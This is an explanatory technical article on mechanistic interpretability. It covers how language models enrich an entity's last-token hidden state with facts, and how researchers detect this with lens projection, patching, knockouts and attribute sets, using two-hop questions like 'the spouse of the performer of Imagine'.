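# Detecting entity enrichment in hidden states with attribute rates and attribute-extraction prompts

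## Two-hop questions and how a hidden state is read

When a large language model reads the name of an entity (a person, a song, a country), facts it learned about that entity in training begin to appear in its vector for the last piece of the name. Researchers call this process enrichment. To detect it, they decode the vector into words and check those words against known attributes of the entity, such as Liverpool for John Lennon's birthplace. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's top-ranked words that match these attributes. An attribute-extraction prompt is a short text, such as "The largest city in x", in which the vector replaces x and the model fills in the answer. Both tools were first used on names. Texts that describe someone without naming them are harder, and the usual example is a two-hop question.

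### Two-hop questions

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The correct continuation is Yoko Ono, and the obvious way to reach it is to combine two facts, or hops: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon, who connects the two facts but isn't mentioned in the sentence, is the bridge entity.

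In notation, a fact is a triple $(e, r, e')$ of an entity, a relation and a second entity, and a two-hop question chains two of them:

$$(e_1, r_1, e_2) = (\text{Imagine, performer, John Lennon}), \quad (e_2, r_2, e_3) = (\text{John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono})$$

The answer is $e_3 = r_2(r_1(e_1))$. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) call a phrase like "the performer of Imagine" a descriptive mention of the bridge entity. The first hop goes from this mention to Lennon, and the second from Lennon to his spouse.

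A model doesn't have to take that route. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) extends the definition to chains of any length, with a bridge entity between consecutive hops. It leaves open whether models split a chain into single hops or encode the combined relation directly, with "performer's spouse" as a single attribute of a song. A model may also be able to answer from only part of the question. Biran and colleagues therefore removed every question that a model still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). Their own example might fail that check, since Ono has a writing credit on the song and a model could get from the title to her without going through Lennon.

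Texts introduce Andrew Johnson as the "17th US president" so often that a model can treat the phrase almost as his name, which leaves only one real hop in a two-hop question that uses it. Greenblatt makes this point in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post of January 2026 ("no-CoT" means that the model must answer at once, without a written chain of thought). On a dataset built to avoid such phrases, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right with meaningless filler numbers after the question and 46% without them.

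Models can fail two-hop questions even when they know both facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) first checked that each model could answer every single-hop question in a chain. Large open models with reasoning switched off then got only 37–64% of the two-hop questions right from memory, though they got all of them right when the prompt contained the facts. The models fail somewhere in connecting the facts they recall, and the final answer doesn't show where, so researchers look inside the model at the point where it should represent Lennon.

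### What a hidden state is

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or its representation, at that layer.

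A layer doesn't replace the vector, it adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the update in one line, leaving out normalisation and bias terms:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position in the text and $\ell$ is the layer. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only part of the model that carries information between positions. It adds information from the states at this position and earlier ones. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time and whose weights seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever every layer so far has added. At the token "Imagine", attention can bring in "performer"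 from a few positions back, and an MLP can then add whatever its weights associate with the combination. If a model does resolve the description at this position, it presumably does so through steps like these.

### Why the last token

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "performer" can't depend on "Imagine", which comes later, and the phrase could still refer to any performer. The whole description is available only from "Imagine" onwards (or from the last token of the title, if it takes several). Geva and colleagues give the same reason for measuring at the last token of a name, which is the only one that attends to all the others in the name. Biran and colleagues label the last token of "Imagine" $t_1$ and the last token of the prompt, "is", $t_2$. They look for Lennon first at $t_1$ and for Ono at $t_2$, where the model has to produce the answer.

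The convention is still standard. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) follows it, but the researchers feed the sentence in twice and take the state from the second mention, because a state can't use text that comes after it. The convention also has drawbacks. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tried to regenerate an entity's name from its hidden states, and averaging the states of all the name's tokens worked better than using the last token's state alone. That test concerns the wording of the name, though, and a state could plausibly lose the exact tokens in "John Lennon" and still carry the birthplace.

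Descriptions pose another problem because the token "Imagine" ends both the description and the song's title, so facts about the song and facts about Lennon would accumulate in the same vector. The state at that token can also draw on "The spouse of", so it may already reflect the second relation. Changing the word order, as in "Imagine's performer", separates the end of the description from the end of the title. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) uses descriptions in both orders, "the country of citizenship of s" and "s's country of citizenship", where s stands for a person.

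### Two ways to read a state

A hidden state is a list of a thousand or more numbers, and nobody can read it directly. The cheapest way to get words out of it is lens projection, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* under the name "logit lens". After its last layer a model multiplies the final state by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gets a score for every possible next token. Lens projection applies the same step early, to a state from the middle of the stack:

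$$p_i^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives a ranked list of tokens. Researchers usually apply the model's final normalisation to the state first, as Yang and colleagues do. The method probably works because each layer adds to the vector it receives, forming a running sum, so the coordinate system tends to stay the same from layer to layer unless training gives it a reason to change. A model could in principle use a different internal code at every layer, and the method might then fail.

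Training pushes the state at each position to predict the next token, so in the late layers the list at "Imagine" will drift towards "is" and other words that could come next. In the early layers the list is often nonsense. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) proposes a correction called the Jacobian lens, $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell}))$. It adds a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final one, averaged over a thousand prompts. This recovers readable words at depths where the plain lens fails, but the output is still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. In their basic form, both lenses rank single tokens, so a name that takes two tokens, like "John Lennon", can never appear on the list.

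Patching gets around that limit by letting the model write. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the general recipe:

1. Run the model on the text under study and copy the hidden state at the chosen token and layer.
2. Start a second run on a different prompt, one that contains a placeholder such as "x".
3. When the second run reaches a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholder's state with the copy.
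4. Let the model carry on from there and generate text.

The second prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. One version lists a few entities with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in "x", so that the model will name and describe whatever the patched state stands for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such a prompt on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model. With the state from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 5, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales. At layer 6, it named Diana and gave her birth and death dates. Across these layers, the last token's hidden state had gradually incorporated the earlier words of the name, starting with the nearest.

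After patching, the state can't receive more information from its original text, but the remaining layers of the second run can still add knowledge of their own. Suppose the copied state encodes only "this is John Lennon" and the second prompt asks for a birthplace. The model may well answer Liverpool, having looked it up after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take a correct answer to mean only that the rest of the computation can get the information out of the state, not that the state already contained it. Lens projection is the extreme case of patching, in which the state goes straight to the last layer and no later layer can add anything.

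### Looking for the name or for the facts

A researcher can check whether the hidden state at "Imagine" represents Lennon by looking for either his name or things associated with him, such as Liverpool or the Beatles.

Yang and colleagues used the bridge entity's name, which seems the more direct target. Their score is the log probability that lens projection assigns to the first token of that name. This works tolerably well for Stevie Wonder, but the first token for John Lennon is presumably "John", which he shares with many other people.

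There are also decent reasons to expect a lens to show facts about an entity without showing its name. A lens ranks the words that a state inclines the model to produce, and a text that has just mentioned someone tends to continue with something about them instead of repeating the name. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top tokens that Geva and colleagues print include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor", but not "Iron" or "Man". The name can also be present in a form that the lens misses. In early layers, Biran and colleagues could often bring out the bridge entity by patching when it was not among the top tokens of the projection. Alternatively, the model may not have identified the entity, and the facts may belong to something else. "Beatles" and "peace" fit the song about as well as the singer, and a model that had only identified "some British musician of the period" might produce a fair number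 of Lennon's attributes by chance.

The reverse can also happen. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" among the top tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" is a common noun and very easy for a lens to detect, and its presence among the top tokens doesn't show which facts about spiders the hidden state also contains.

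Shi's results are more troubling. After fine-tuning (further training on a few sentences) on a changed fact, such as a certain person now being a citizen of Japan, models repeated the new fact 97–100% of the time. But they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that needed it as a bridge, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. Shi then compared the state at the end of the description with the states that the original model forms when it reads only the name of the new entity or the old one. In Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 24 of 28, the state was closer to the new entity in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before the fine-tuning. So the model could say "Japan" even though, in most questions, its state at the end of a description like "the country she is a citizen of" was still closer to the old entity. Shi measured distances between vectors and did not count facts,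 and models may use knowledge from their original training better than knowledge edited in afterwards. Still, getting the right name out of a model is poor evidence that the facts about that entity are present too.

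## What it means for a token to be enriched with facts about an entity

Mark Messier is a retired hockey player who spent his NHL career with the Edmonton Oilers, the New York Rangers and the Vancouver Canucks. When Geva and colleagues applied lens projection to the last token of his name in GPT-2, the top tokens at layer 25 included "Jr", "Sr" and "era". At layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers". The layers in between added facts about Messier that aren't part of his name.

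To make this exact, let $A(e)$ be the set of attributes of an entity $e$:

$$A(e) = \{\, e' : (e, r, e') \text{ is a fact for some relation } r \,\}$$

A token is enriched with facts about $e$ by layer $\ell$ if a decoder recovers more of $A(e)$ from its hidden state $h^{\ell}$ than from its starting vector $h^0$. The baseline is needed because the vocabulary's vectors already carry some associations. In GPT-2, the best-scoring token of a name had an attributes rate of 19.3% on average before any layer had run. Enrichment also depends on the decoder, so lens projection and patching can give different results for the same state. The definition covers the entity's attributes in general, regardless of the question.

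### Recognising the entity

A model can represent who a text is about before it retrieves any facts about them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the best candidate neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in layers 0–5. Barack Obama's was in layer 2. When the researchers reversed and amplified that neuron's activity, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of normal, while recall of facts about Trump barely changed.

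In the opposite experiment, they took questions like "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X an average entity's state, and switched on one entity's neuron. On questions that the model could answer from the real name, this put a correct answer among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. They tuned the strength separately for each entity, which inflates the result. The neuron probably signals the entity's identity, which later layers use to look up facts, since a single neuron in layer 2 is unlikely to hold Obama's wife, birthplace and party. The last word of the name evidently matters too, because "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" share a neuron. The causal effects were weaker in the other six models.

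A hidden state can also mark an entity as familiar when the model has no facts about it to retrieve. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the hidden states of Gemma 2 models that separate entities the model can recall facts about, such as LeBron James, from ones it can't, such as the fictional player Wilson Brown. The model declined to answer a question about Brown, but when the researchers strengthened the "known entity" direction, it gave a made-up answer.

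### Holding words associated with the entity

Messier's top tokens at layer 35 also included "Islanders" and "Leafs", two teams he never played for. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Such words show that the hidden state encodes the right topic, but not that it encodes facts about the person. MLPs seem to add whole topics at once. For Mark Walters, an English footballer, one component of an MLP's output promoted "midfielder" and "striker" together with "touchdowns" and "rebounds".

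One way to separate facts about an entity from its general topic is to compare its attributes with those of another entity. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each MLP update at the last token of a name favours that entity's attributes over a different entity's. The difference was positive in all five models they tested. With attributes from a curated set of facts, its peak before the final layer ranged from 0.395 in Qwen2.5-7B down to 0.073 in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is the 48-layer model used in the 2023 experiments, so the entity-specific part of its enrichment may be rather small. However, the measure covers only one layer's update, not the whole accumulated state.

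Kukreja and colleagues also put irrelevant sentences before questions, as in "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". The irrelevant words were enriched with their own associations, much as the country was. But the names in "When Mary and John went to the store" showed no comparable enrichment with facts, presumably because they don't refer to anyone in particular. Models seem to enrich whatever they have associations for, whether or not the question needs it, which would include the song in "the performer of Imagine".

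### Holding the answer to one question

In "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" can't depend on "owned", which comes later, so it is the same whatever the prompt goes on to ask about the company. The answer, "Apple", needn't rank high in the lens projection of that state, and such answers usually don't. At the layers where GPT-2 extracted the answer, its average rank in the projection of the subject's state was about 1,000th. Dozens of the entity's other attributes can rank near the top while the requested one ranks far below them.

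Enrichment works differently in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and let tokens attend in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines one such model, in which first-layer attention merges the wording of the relation into the subject's state. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to that wording preserved 84% of the first-layer attention effect, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. The subject's state is therefore specific to the question from the start. A left-to-right model can do something similar only if the relation comes before the name.

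### The three-step account of 2023

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 questions each, using only questions the model answered correctly. They propose that recall takes three steps. First, early MLPs enrich the last token of the subject. Then information about the relation moves to the final token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token in the upper layers uses the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's hidden state.

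The evidence for this order comes from blocking attention. Stopping GPT-2's final token from attending to the subject across nine neighbouring layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words at earlier layers reduced the probability by 35–45%.

To locate the extraction, they applied lens projection to what each attention sublayer adds to the final token. They counted an extraction event whenever the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, 68.2% of the questions had at least one event, and the share fell to 30.2% when the final token couldn't attend to the subject. In about 30% of the events, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". In those cases the head may supply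 much of the fact, which makes a correct final answer weaker evidence about what the subject's state contained.

The order is the same in newer models. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, swapped final-token states between prompts in four models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Phi families. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of France, a state from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French" if it carries the relation. A state from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo" if it carries the entity. The relation took effect 10–16 layers before the entity did.

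Agarwal also swapped the states at the entity's own token, and this worked 90–100% of the time from the earliest layers. That result is weak evidence of enrichment, because a swap so early is almost the same as changing the word "France" to "Japan" and letting the model look up the rest. The timing at the final token also varies between models. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that information about which country a question concerns began to steer Qwen's later layers while the answer was still forming, but it found no sustained period of this kind in Llama.

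### Cancelling the updates

Geva and colleagues tested the first step by deleting updates at the last subject token. For ten consecutive layers they set either the MLP term or the attention term of the layer equation to zero:

$$m_i^{\ell'} = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad a_i^{\ell'} = 0, \qquad \ell' = \ell, \ldots, \min(\ell + 9, L)$$

Cancelling the early MLP updates cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2, where it is normally high, by about 88% on average. Cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

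This is strong evidence that GPT-2's early MLPs are necessary for enrichment. It doesn't quite show that their updates consist of facts, because zeroing ten of these MLPs also removes everything else they contribute. Kukreja and colleagues note the same limitation in their own version of the test. Cancelling early MLP updates at the subject also lowered the correct answer's score in newer models, but the cancelled updates included much besides the attributes the researchers were tracking.

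Geva and colleagues also tested whether extraction needs the enrichment. They took the subject's states from an early point (the starting vectors or layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and fed them to the attention sublayers of later layers, so that attention received a less enriched subject. Extraction events fell by up to 50%. Substituting early states for the other words of the prompt had a weaker effect, and those words seem to need very few layers of processing. Enrichment therefore matters for recall, but many extractions still occur without most of it. Some of these probably come from attention heads that already link a subject's token to the answer.

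### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the knockouts on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, zeroing five consecutive layers instead of ten. They also changed the score. The attributes rate counts a token only if it matches a word in the attribute set exactly, which penalises a model for producing a synonym. Their objects rate accepts near matches:

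$$\text{objects rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{|\{t \in T : \text{sim}(t, o) \ge 0.7 \text{ for some } o \in O\}|}{|T|}$$

$T$ is the model's top 50 tokens, and $O$ is a set of candidate words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The similarity comes from Sentence-BERT, a model that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. "Purchase" and "buy" (0.87) count as a match, as do "computer" and "laptop" (0.71), but "movie" and "cinema" (0.68) fall just short. The objects rate therefore counts words that match in meaning but not in wording, but it also counts more words that are merely associated with the subject. It is a poor measure of how many facts a state holds, though it is probably good enough for comparing two knockouts in the same model.

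Blocking the early MLPs caused the large drop in most GPT and LLaMA models, as in 2023, while blocking early attention caused it in most Qwen models. Model family doesn't fully explain the difference, because LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues couldn't find the cause. MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not predict which pattern a model would show.

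Their other experiments make the case for attention less clear. In one, they distorted the subject with noise, restored a clean state, and measured how much of the recovery depended on each sublayer. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disabling the most important MLP layers removed 84% of the recovery, while disabling the most important attention layers removed only 8%. Choe and colleagues argue that this method underestimates attention's role because information can flow around a disabled attention layer. They may well be right, but the conclusion about Qwen then rests mainly on the knockouts.

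Attention could also be necessary without being the source of the facts. Ferrando and colleagues observed early attention heads in Gemma 2 merging the parts of a name into its last token, and an MLP at "Merkel" can hardly look up facts about Angela Merkel before attention has moved information there from "Angela". Merging names can't fully explain the Qwen result, because early attention still mattered in a test with single-token subjects. Still, of the models Kukreja and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B had the MLP updates most specific to the subject. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that early MLPs and early attention at the entity's tokens both mattered in every language model it tested. Most likely, Qwen's MLPs do write facts into the hidden state but depend more heavily on the output of early attention.

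### Paths that skip layers

The knockouts delete blocks of layers to test what the model can no longer do without them. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead looked for the smallest set of layers with which the model still produces the answer. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

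The first step is locking, which means taking the states at Merkel's name after some layer and feeding them unchanged into every later layer, so that the name receives no further processing. The path ends at the earliest layer where the states can be locked and the model still answers "German".

Next they isolate a few of the layers before that point. They run the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and record the states at his name. The first layer they keep receives Merkel's starting vectors, each later kept layer receives the output of the previous kept one, and the skipped layers receive Gates's states. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. Each time, the search jumps as far ahead as it can while keeping the answer "German". In the example, a jump to layer 5 produces "English", a jump to layer 4 produces "German", and the next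 jump reaches layer 8. To find backup paths, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search and let it run past the original end point.

They applied this to 2,000 questions per model:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the starting vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
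| Questions with a different backup path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the backup path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the backup path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths skip no layers. The search forces the model onto the backup paths, and Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses them in an ordinary run. When they stopped feeding Gates's states into the skipped layers, the main paths hardly changed, but the backups ended about three or four layers later.

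These results make it unlikely that enrichment happens at a single layer. Even the state at the end of the path often isn't enough. When later layers received only that state and every earlier layer received Gates's, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the questions and Qwen on 56%. Information evidently moves from the name to later tokens at several layers. The number of layers needed also seems to depend on the kind of fact. Questions about continents sometimes needed fewer layers than questions about headquarters, though the ranking of relations differed between the two models.

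The layer at which a token appears enriched also depends on the method. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, locking puts the end of the necessary processing at about layer 5, but the MLP updates that Kukreja and colleagues measured in the same model favour the subject's own attributes most strongly at layer 30, excluding the final layer. Lens projection is biased towards later layers because it is unreliable at early ones, and late updates may mostly prepare the next word. Locking is biased towards earlier layers because the model's answer can include facts that attention heads supply after the state is frozen. Layer 5 is therefore where the state becomes good enough for one answer, which can be well before a lens shows the entity's attributes.

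## Building the set of attributes to look for

Counting Lennon's attributes in a hidden state requires deciding what counts as an attribute. Ideally the count would use every attribute in $A(e)$, but no one has a complete list for any entity. Researchers instead use an attribute set, which is either a bag of words from texts about the entity or a list of facts written as triples. A bag of words can have over a thousand entries and takes no manual work, so it suits the broad question of whether a state has gained a lot of material related to the entity. A list of triples may have only a few dozen entries, but each is true of the entity, and a researcher can see which facts the state yields.

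### A bag of words from Wikipedia

Geva and colleagues built their sets automatically because people tend to disagree when they rate how closely two words are related. For each subject, the recipe is:

1. Search the English Wikipedia (a copy from October 2021) for the subject's name and take the top 100 paragraphs. The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks a text higher the more often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight.
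2. Keep only the paragraphs where the exact name appears, either in the text or in the title of the page or section. Otherwise a search for "2020 Summer Olympics" would bring in paragraphs about the 2004 Games.
3. Split these paragraphs into tokens with the tokeniser of the model under study, so that every entry is something a lens can rank.
4. Remove duplicates, tokens of fewer than three characters, and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "which").

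This left an average of 58.1 paragraphs and 1,154.4 tokens per subject for GPT-2. For GPT-J, which had its own sample of subjects, the averages were 54.3 paragraphs and 1,073.1 tokens.

A set of 1,154 tokens covers about 2.3% of GPT-2's vocabulary, but the top tokens in a lens projection aren't drawn at random, so they may match more often than that. Stopword lists consist mostly of function words, so words like "first" and "American" probably remain in nearly every set. The recipe also doesn't remove the subject's own name. GPT-2 splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and all of these except "ro" are long enough to stay in his set, so a state that only reproduces the name can still produce matches.

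Some hits are false because a word can enter the set just by appearing in a paragraph that mentions the subject, whatever the connection. Paragraphs about Mark Messier probably mention the Islanders because he played against them, so "Islanders" would count as one of his attributes. One fact can also count twice, since "Hockey" and "hockey" are separate tokens. Some misses are false too. GPT-2's top tokens for Iron Man include "2" and "3", presumably from the titles of the film's sequels, but the rule about short tokens excludes both.

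These problems matter little when comparing layers at the same name, because every layer is scored against the same bag. They matter much more at a description that identifies John Lennon by his song "Imagine". Texts about Lennon often discuss the song, so his bag contains much of its vocabulary, and a state that held facts only about the song would still score well.

### Lists of facts

The best-known ready-made list is in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). It has 47 relations, and the 26 factual ones contain 9,696 pairs, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet. Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and the rest from CounterFact, the collection of prompts that Geva and colleagues also used. Each relation has a prompt template, such as "[s] plays the", so the data is easy to reuse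 for extraction prompts.

The data contains few facts about any one person because it is organised by relation. For a musician like Lennon, it could supply his mother, father, native language, occupation and instrument, but it has no relation for a person's birthplace or spouse. Wikidata itself is a better starting point for collecting twenty or thirty facts about one entity, though using it requires settling several details.

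An attribute can have several aliases. For example, a model may express Lennon's nationality as "British", "Britain" or "UK". Accepting only one form misses the others, while counting each form separately can count the same fact three times. Grouping the forms under one fact and counting it once avoids both problems.

**Multi-token values.** Hernandez and colleagues score only the first token of a value, so "New York City" becomes "New", which also fits New Zealand. LLaMA's tokeniser splits years into digits, which gives every recent birth year the same first token, so they left out the two relations about years for that model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead let the model write up to 20 tokens after patching and looked for the whole value in the text. A lens can't do this because it only scores single tokens.

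Some attribute values apply to all or nearly all entities of a type. "Human" is true of every person, and "singer" of nearly everyone who performs a song, so a model can predict both from the word "performer" alone. One remedy is to calculate the share of comparable entities with each value and drop any value above a cutoff, such as a tenth. The cutoff is arbitrary, but almost any would remove the worst cases.

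**Popular defaults.** A decoder that answers "English" for everyone's native language will often be right. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) deals with this in an experiment on five models, which trains linear probes (simple decoders that the researchers fit to examples) to read facts from the state at the last token of a name. It compares them with a decoder that always gives the relation's most common value. For a relation $r$ over a set of entities $E$, that baseline is

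$$b_r = \max_v \frac{|\{e \in E : r(e) = v\}|}{|E|}$$

If 60% of the people in a dataset speak English, $b_r$ is 0.6, and a decoder that gets 65% right has learned little about individuals. Almost any decoder looks impressive compared with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, which would be right about once in 100,000 tries. The probes clearly beat both baselines.

They also did better on some kinds of entity than on others. At the best layer, their mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.69 for people but 0.44 for films. This measure averages one divided by the position of the correct answer, so 1 means that the correct answer always came first. The relations differ between people and films, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, extracting more facts from a singer's hidden state than from a song's doesn't necessarily mean that the singer's state holds more.

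The kind of value an attribute takes also matters. Hernandez and colleagues tried to predict GPT-J's answers from the subject's hidden state with several linear methods. None matched the model's answer on more than 6% of questions about company CEOs, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted. The methods failed most often on relations whose values are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at one layer. However, they fitted each linear map to only eight examples, and *Geometric Factual Recall*, with more data per relation, found a linear signal for every category of entity it tested. Lens projection is close to a linear method and involves no training, so with a list full of parents, children and bandmates, it will probably underestimate how much a state encodes.

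### Checking that the model knows each fact

A model can't enrich a token with a fact it never learned, and a list should leave such facts out. The usual check is to ask. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts that each model completed correctly after a few examples, which left GPT-J with 4,652 of the 9,696. The losses are uneven:

| Relation | Facts in the list | GPT-J correct | GPT-2 XL correct |
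|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 919 | 720 | 697 |
| Instrument | 513 | 238 | 144 |
| Occupation | 821 | 132 | 42 |
| Mother | 994 | 183 | 84 |

The remaining examples skew towards relations with few possible values, where a default guess is most often right. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a looser check that accepts the answer anywhere in the model's next 20 tokens. Even so, only 46 of the 1,104 two-hop questions they built from the same data remained after they required Vicuna 13B to pass on both facts. Recent models can recall far more facts, so the filter would remove fewer questions.

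A model can fail the check even when it has the fact, because the prompt can lead it to a different answer. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then let it finish the sentence a third time. On 11,891 of these prompts, the model almost never gave the true answer. But when they applied a linear decoder for the relation to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer was among the decoder's top three tokens 71% of the time.

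Passing is weak evidence too, because a model can get the answer right without recalling the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with invented people. GPT-2 XL completes "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" with "Japan". It also gives Canada as the citizenship of Balo Windhair, where the wording of the prompt is enough to suggest the country.

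They then examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Geva and colleagues used a sample of the same size, drawn by the same procedure, for their GPT-2 experiments. The tests were simple:

- To detect answers that come from the wording, replace the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and see whether the answer is still among the model's top ten tokens.
- To detect answers that come from the sound of a name, ask the model to complete "[X] is a common name in the following country:", or the same with "city", and look for the answer in the top ten again.
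- To estimate whether the model could have memorised the fact at all, look up how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had in 2019, and treat a score below 1,000 as unlikely.

Of the 1,209 correct answers, 510 may rest on such cues (335 on the wording, 155 on the name and 20 on both). About 478, or 40%, passed all the tests and had a subject popular enough for recall to be likely. Some of those may still be guesses, because Saynova and colleagues treat an answer as confident only if it is among the top three for at least five paraphrases of the question, and CounterFact has just one prompt per fact. Eight of the prompts contain the word "not". For example, the model completes "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the" with "French", which is marked correct.

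Saynova and colleagues built separate groups of prompts for recall, guesses and heuristics, and repeated the experiment that stops GPT-2 XL's final token from attending to the subject. This cut the probability of the answer by up to about 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesses, but barely changed it for heuristics. A correct answer that the model infers from the wording therefore gives little reason to expect the fact in the subject's state. The comparison is somewhat biased because the heuristics prompts used invented subjects, about whom the model had nothing to recall. For a real person, a model may well have both a cue in the wording and a memory of the fact.

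The filters also miss some guesses and may reject real recall. They missed 1,771 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects, such as "philosophy" as the field of Nina Schopenhauer. For someone as famous as Lennon, the name test could misclassify recall as a heuristic, because a model that has stored his birthplace might name Liverpool as a place where "John Lennon" is a common name.

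The phrase "the performer of Imagine" leaves out Lennon's name, so the model can't guess attributes directly from how the name sounds. It could still guess some from the wording or from the title, since an English title suggests an English-speaking performer. A natural way to adapt the test is to ask each extraction question about "a singer" instead of Lennon and drop the facts that the model still gets right.

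### Separating Lennon from "Imagine"

Yoko Ono's name is useless as evidence that a model has retrieved Lennon. If "Ono" ranks high in the hidden state at "Imagine", it may come from her writing credit on the song, her marriage to Lennon, or a jump from the whole question to its answer. Lennon's own name has a similar problem, because he is the song's performer and composer, so ordinary enrichment of the song would add "Lennon" as an attribute.

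What's needed are attributes that belong to Lennon and not to the song, or discriminating attributes. With $e_1$ for the song, $e_2$ for Lennon and $e_3$ for the answer, the set is

$$D = A(e_2) \setminus \big(A(e_1) \cup \{e_3\}\big)$$

Here is how this works on a list of 24 facts about Lennon, with a few precautions that go beyond the formula:

| Reason for removing or keeping | Values | Number |
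|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the question | Yoko Ono, Cynthia Powell | 2 |
| Linked to the song | singer, songwriter, peace activist, English, keyboards, rock, Apple, New York, Plastic Ono Band | 9 |
| Also a fact about Ono | Sean | 1 |
| True of very many musicians | human, guitar | 2 |
| Common in texts about the song | the Beatles, Paul McCartney, 1980, Julian | 4 |
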